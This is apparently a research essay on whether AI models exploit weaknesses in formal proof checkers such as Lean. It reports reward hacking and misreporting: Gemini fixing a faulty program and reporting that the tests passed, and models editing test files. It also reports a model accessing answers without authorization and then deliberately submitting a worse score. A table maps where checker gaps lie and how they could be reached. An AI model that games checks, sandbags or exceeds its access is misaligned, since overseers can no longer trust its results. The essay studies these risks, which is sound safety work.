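A model can exploit only the gaps it can reach, and the people who run the check have a lot of control over which ones those are. A model that could submit only exported proof data could not have used Patrick Hulin's kernel bug, which required running code beside the kernel. The reference count overflow could be exploited only on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Comparator also lets a person set the theorem statement in advance. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially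 robust* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors will be random rather than chosen by an adversary.

This is harder for software, where a model may write the program, the specification and the translation. The article describes asking an early version of Gemini to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini fixed the program, ran the tests on the fixed version and reported that they passed. If a model did this while translating code for a verifier, the proof would not apply to the program people actually run.

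The four places differ a lot in how easily a model can reach a gap and how easily people can detect its use:

| Place | What a model needs to reach a gap | What would reveal its use |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nothing unusual if the task is already weak, or if the model writes the definitions | A person reading the statement and definitions, or tests with outputs known to be wrong |
| Translator | Ordinary source code that uses a mistranslated feature | Running source and target on the same inputs, if the inputs include the right case |
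| Kernel | A malformed expression that survives export | A kernel with different code, or inspection of the exported proof |
| Runtime | Extreme inputs, or permission to run code beside the checker | A sandbox, a checker with a different runtime, or memory-checking tools |

Specifications are the most worrying of the four, because a model can exploit a weak one with a valid proof. The proof contains no malformed expression to find, and checking it with more kernels doesn't help. Kernel exploits are the least worrying, because they need something odd in the proof, which anyone can still examine.

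*Break the Formal Semantics* (Robinson) invites the public to find programs on which a Lean model of Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, disagrees with the real compiler and the machine that runs its output. The contest software runs both and compares return values, errors, event logs and stored data. It distinguishes cases where the Lean model rejects a valid program from cases where it gives a wrong answer. Only the wrong answers could let someone prove something false about a real contract. A contest like this is a good way to find them, but an AI model under training could be searching for the same disagreements.

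### Whether models find gaps, and why

AI helped find Hulin's kernel bug, the string function with two meanings and several of the other Lean bugs of 2026. These cases leave little doubt that AI can find gaps when people ask it to, but they don't show that a model would look for one when its task was to prove a theorem.

Evidence from training is weaker. Tan's Dafny model and DeepSeek's smaller prover only had to try something that happened to work, without needing to understand the checker.

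Deliberate deception would also require the model to know that its result was false and submit it because it expected the checker to accept it. Breitner wrote on December 3, 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This is the best objection to the third premise, and it comes from someone who spent much of the year working on this problem.

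Models have deceived other kinds of checker, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from developers and evaluators. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

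One possible reason for the lack of similar cases in Lean is that its kernel is much harder to exploit than a set of tests. Another is that honest proofs have become easier to find than kernel bugs. Neither is much reason to worry less about weak specifications, which are easier to exploit than a kernel or a set of tests. The known cases also wouldn't include any deception that fully succeeded.

### How often accepted work would be wrong

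Even a rare false acceptance can matter if correct answers are rarer. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of a model's attempts are correct and accepted, and a fraction $e$ are wrong but accepted anyway. The share of accepted work that is wrong is then

$$\frac{e}{c+e}.$$

The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate for any real checker. They assume that 3 attempts in 1,000 are wrong but accepted, so $e = 0.003$:

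| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 0.3% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 75% |

In every row, the checker accepts the same number of wrong answers per thousand attempts. But the share of accepted answers that are right falls from almost all on easy tasks to less than half on the hardest. The hardest tasks are also the ones people most want AI to do, and the ones where they are least able to tell whether an answer is right.

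Running the model until something passes doesn't change the result. The chance that the first accepted attempt is a wrong one is

$$e + (1-c-e)\,e + (1-c-e)^2 e + \cdots = \frac{e}{c+e}.$$

If the task is impossible, then $c = 0$ and every accepted answer is wrong, however small $e$ is. If $e = 0.0001$, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 10,000 attempts is about 63 percent. A lab that attempts thousands of open problems thousands of times each should therefore expect some false acceptances unless $e$ is far smaller.

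By comparison, in a real case, Vamshi and Yang's larger tree search, the missing proofs made up 43 percent of the accepted solutions, although that percentage counts problems rather than attempts.

The formula treats attempts as independent, but a model that has found one kernel bug can reuse it on the next task, so $e$ might stay near zero for a long time and then jump. The formula also leaves out the effect of training, which changes both fractions. A trick that works on any statement earns a reward on every task, so it may spread faster than an honest proof, which usually helps only with similar problems.

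The formula also leaves out any checks made after a result is accepted. Suppose these later checks catch 99 percent of the false acceptances and reject no correct work. In the last row of the table, the wrong share would then fall from 75 percent to about 3 percent, because only 3 wrong results per 100,000 attempts would remain alongside 100 correct ones. The next question is whether later checks come close to that accuracy.

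### A bet on expert review

In September 2026, two people who work on formal verification bet $256 on this. Max von Hippel, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods, thinks an AI-generated false proof will get past expert reviewers for a while. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms (programs that inspect or change how Lean works) at the Mathlib Initiative, thinks it won't. The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity. Von Hippel wins if all of the following happen:

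- Within a year of the announcement, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof.
- The proof gets attention on the Lean community's forum, for example because it claims a significant result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- The proof passes Comparator.
- The proof has a flaw, either a subtly wrong statement or a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean, and people take at least 48 hours to discover it.

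Both expect more soundness bugs and expect models to cheat, but they disagree about how well the cheating will be hidden. Von Hippel points out that money is going into reinforcement learning on tasks that a machine can check, of which he considers theorem proving the best, and that such training consistently produces models that cheat. He suspects that this may have happened already, since he doesn't know whether OpenAI found all of its Lean bugs by searching for them. OpenAI's use of an AI specialised in cybersecurity suggests a deliberate search. His background is partly in security, where people have repeatedly found attacks that nobody's assumptions covered, such as row-hammer. Programmers can also write code that people find almost impossible to follow, and he doubts that reviewers will catch every well-hidden trick.

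Thomas argues that such tricks are brittle because an exploit has to get past the kernel and also look normal under every other tool a suspicious expert might use. The type behind the false Collatz disproof failed this test, since the elaborator rejects it and Lean's interactive display produces an error when someone tries to inspect it. An expert could automatically rerun the elaborator on every definition in a library.

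He also thinks an exploit can hide in only a limited number of places. Code that interferes with Lean's normal processing has to call certain distinctive functions, which a reviewer can often find with a text search. An exploit in the proof itself has to pass through the exported file, which experts can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine for as long as they like.

This argument about kernel exploits is strong as long as someone looks at the code. Thomas worries about a small exploit in a huge library, now that models can write 100 million lines. An ordinary reviewer may not even be able to compile such a library. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave the author temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

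Thomas also concedes that his analysis barely covers wrong statements, which may be von Hippel's best chance of winning. If the statement supplied to Comparator is subtly wrong, a valid proof of it will pass, and inspecting the proof will reveal nothing strange. The two agree that a win for von Hippel would be a sign of serious misalignment, but under their terms he could just as well win because of an honest mistake, such as a bad definition that no model intended to exploit.

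No known proof had met the bet's terms by early December 2026, and the bet runs until September 2027. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle it, because that proof is correct. It shows expert review at its best, with many volunteers and a statement that specialists had already vetted. Few results will get that much attention, and a theorem with thousands of lines of new definitions would be much harder to certify even with as many volunteers.

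The terms also can't cover the worst outcome, because if a false proof fooled everyone for the whole year, nobody would know to pay von Hippel.

The bet is about published proofs, which people have a reason to read. During training, a pipeline may reward hundreds of thousands of answers that nobody reads. Even if Thomas is right about expert review, a model could earn many rewards for false results before anyone inspected one.

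### Whether the habit carries over

A model may learn a trick without learning a general habit of cheating. For example, the command that DeepSeek's smaller prover relied on does not work against a pipeline with the right check. If this is typical, fixing each gap also deals with the behaviour the model learned from it.

Højmark and colleagues looked for what they call reward-seeking, a more general tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly because a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. So they changed what the model believed about the grader.

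They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

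| Version of o3 | Believed that the grader rewards finishing | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

With training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted, and the effect of that belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Training hadn't simply made the model dishonest, because the late model was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty.

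They repeated the test with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents.

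The result most relevant to new checkers comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. After this training, beliefs about the grader shifted one style choice by an average of 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, up from 33, but by only 15 in Kimi K2.5, up from 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so at least in gpt-oss-120b, learning to cheat in one way seems to have strengthened a broader tendency to please the grader.

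These results support only limited conclusions about proof checkers. The evidence of growth over training comes from one run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The o3 versions were unreleased intermediate ones without safety training. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents extensively to get reliable results, and they aren't sure the method will keep working on models that can recognise an implanted belief.

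A model can also be inclined to please a checker without knowing how to fool it. The model learned from the documents what its grader rewarded. To exploit a kernel, it would still have to find a bug, and a sound kernel has none, however strongly the model is inclined to look. If the specification is weak, that inclination may be nearly all a model needs, since the program that earns the reward is often the easiest one to write.

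Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during training because it might give early warning that a grader has begun to reward unintended behaviour. For proof checkers, a more direct test would be to train a model with a faulty checker, replace that checker with a sound one, and count how often the model looks for another fault.
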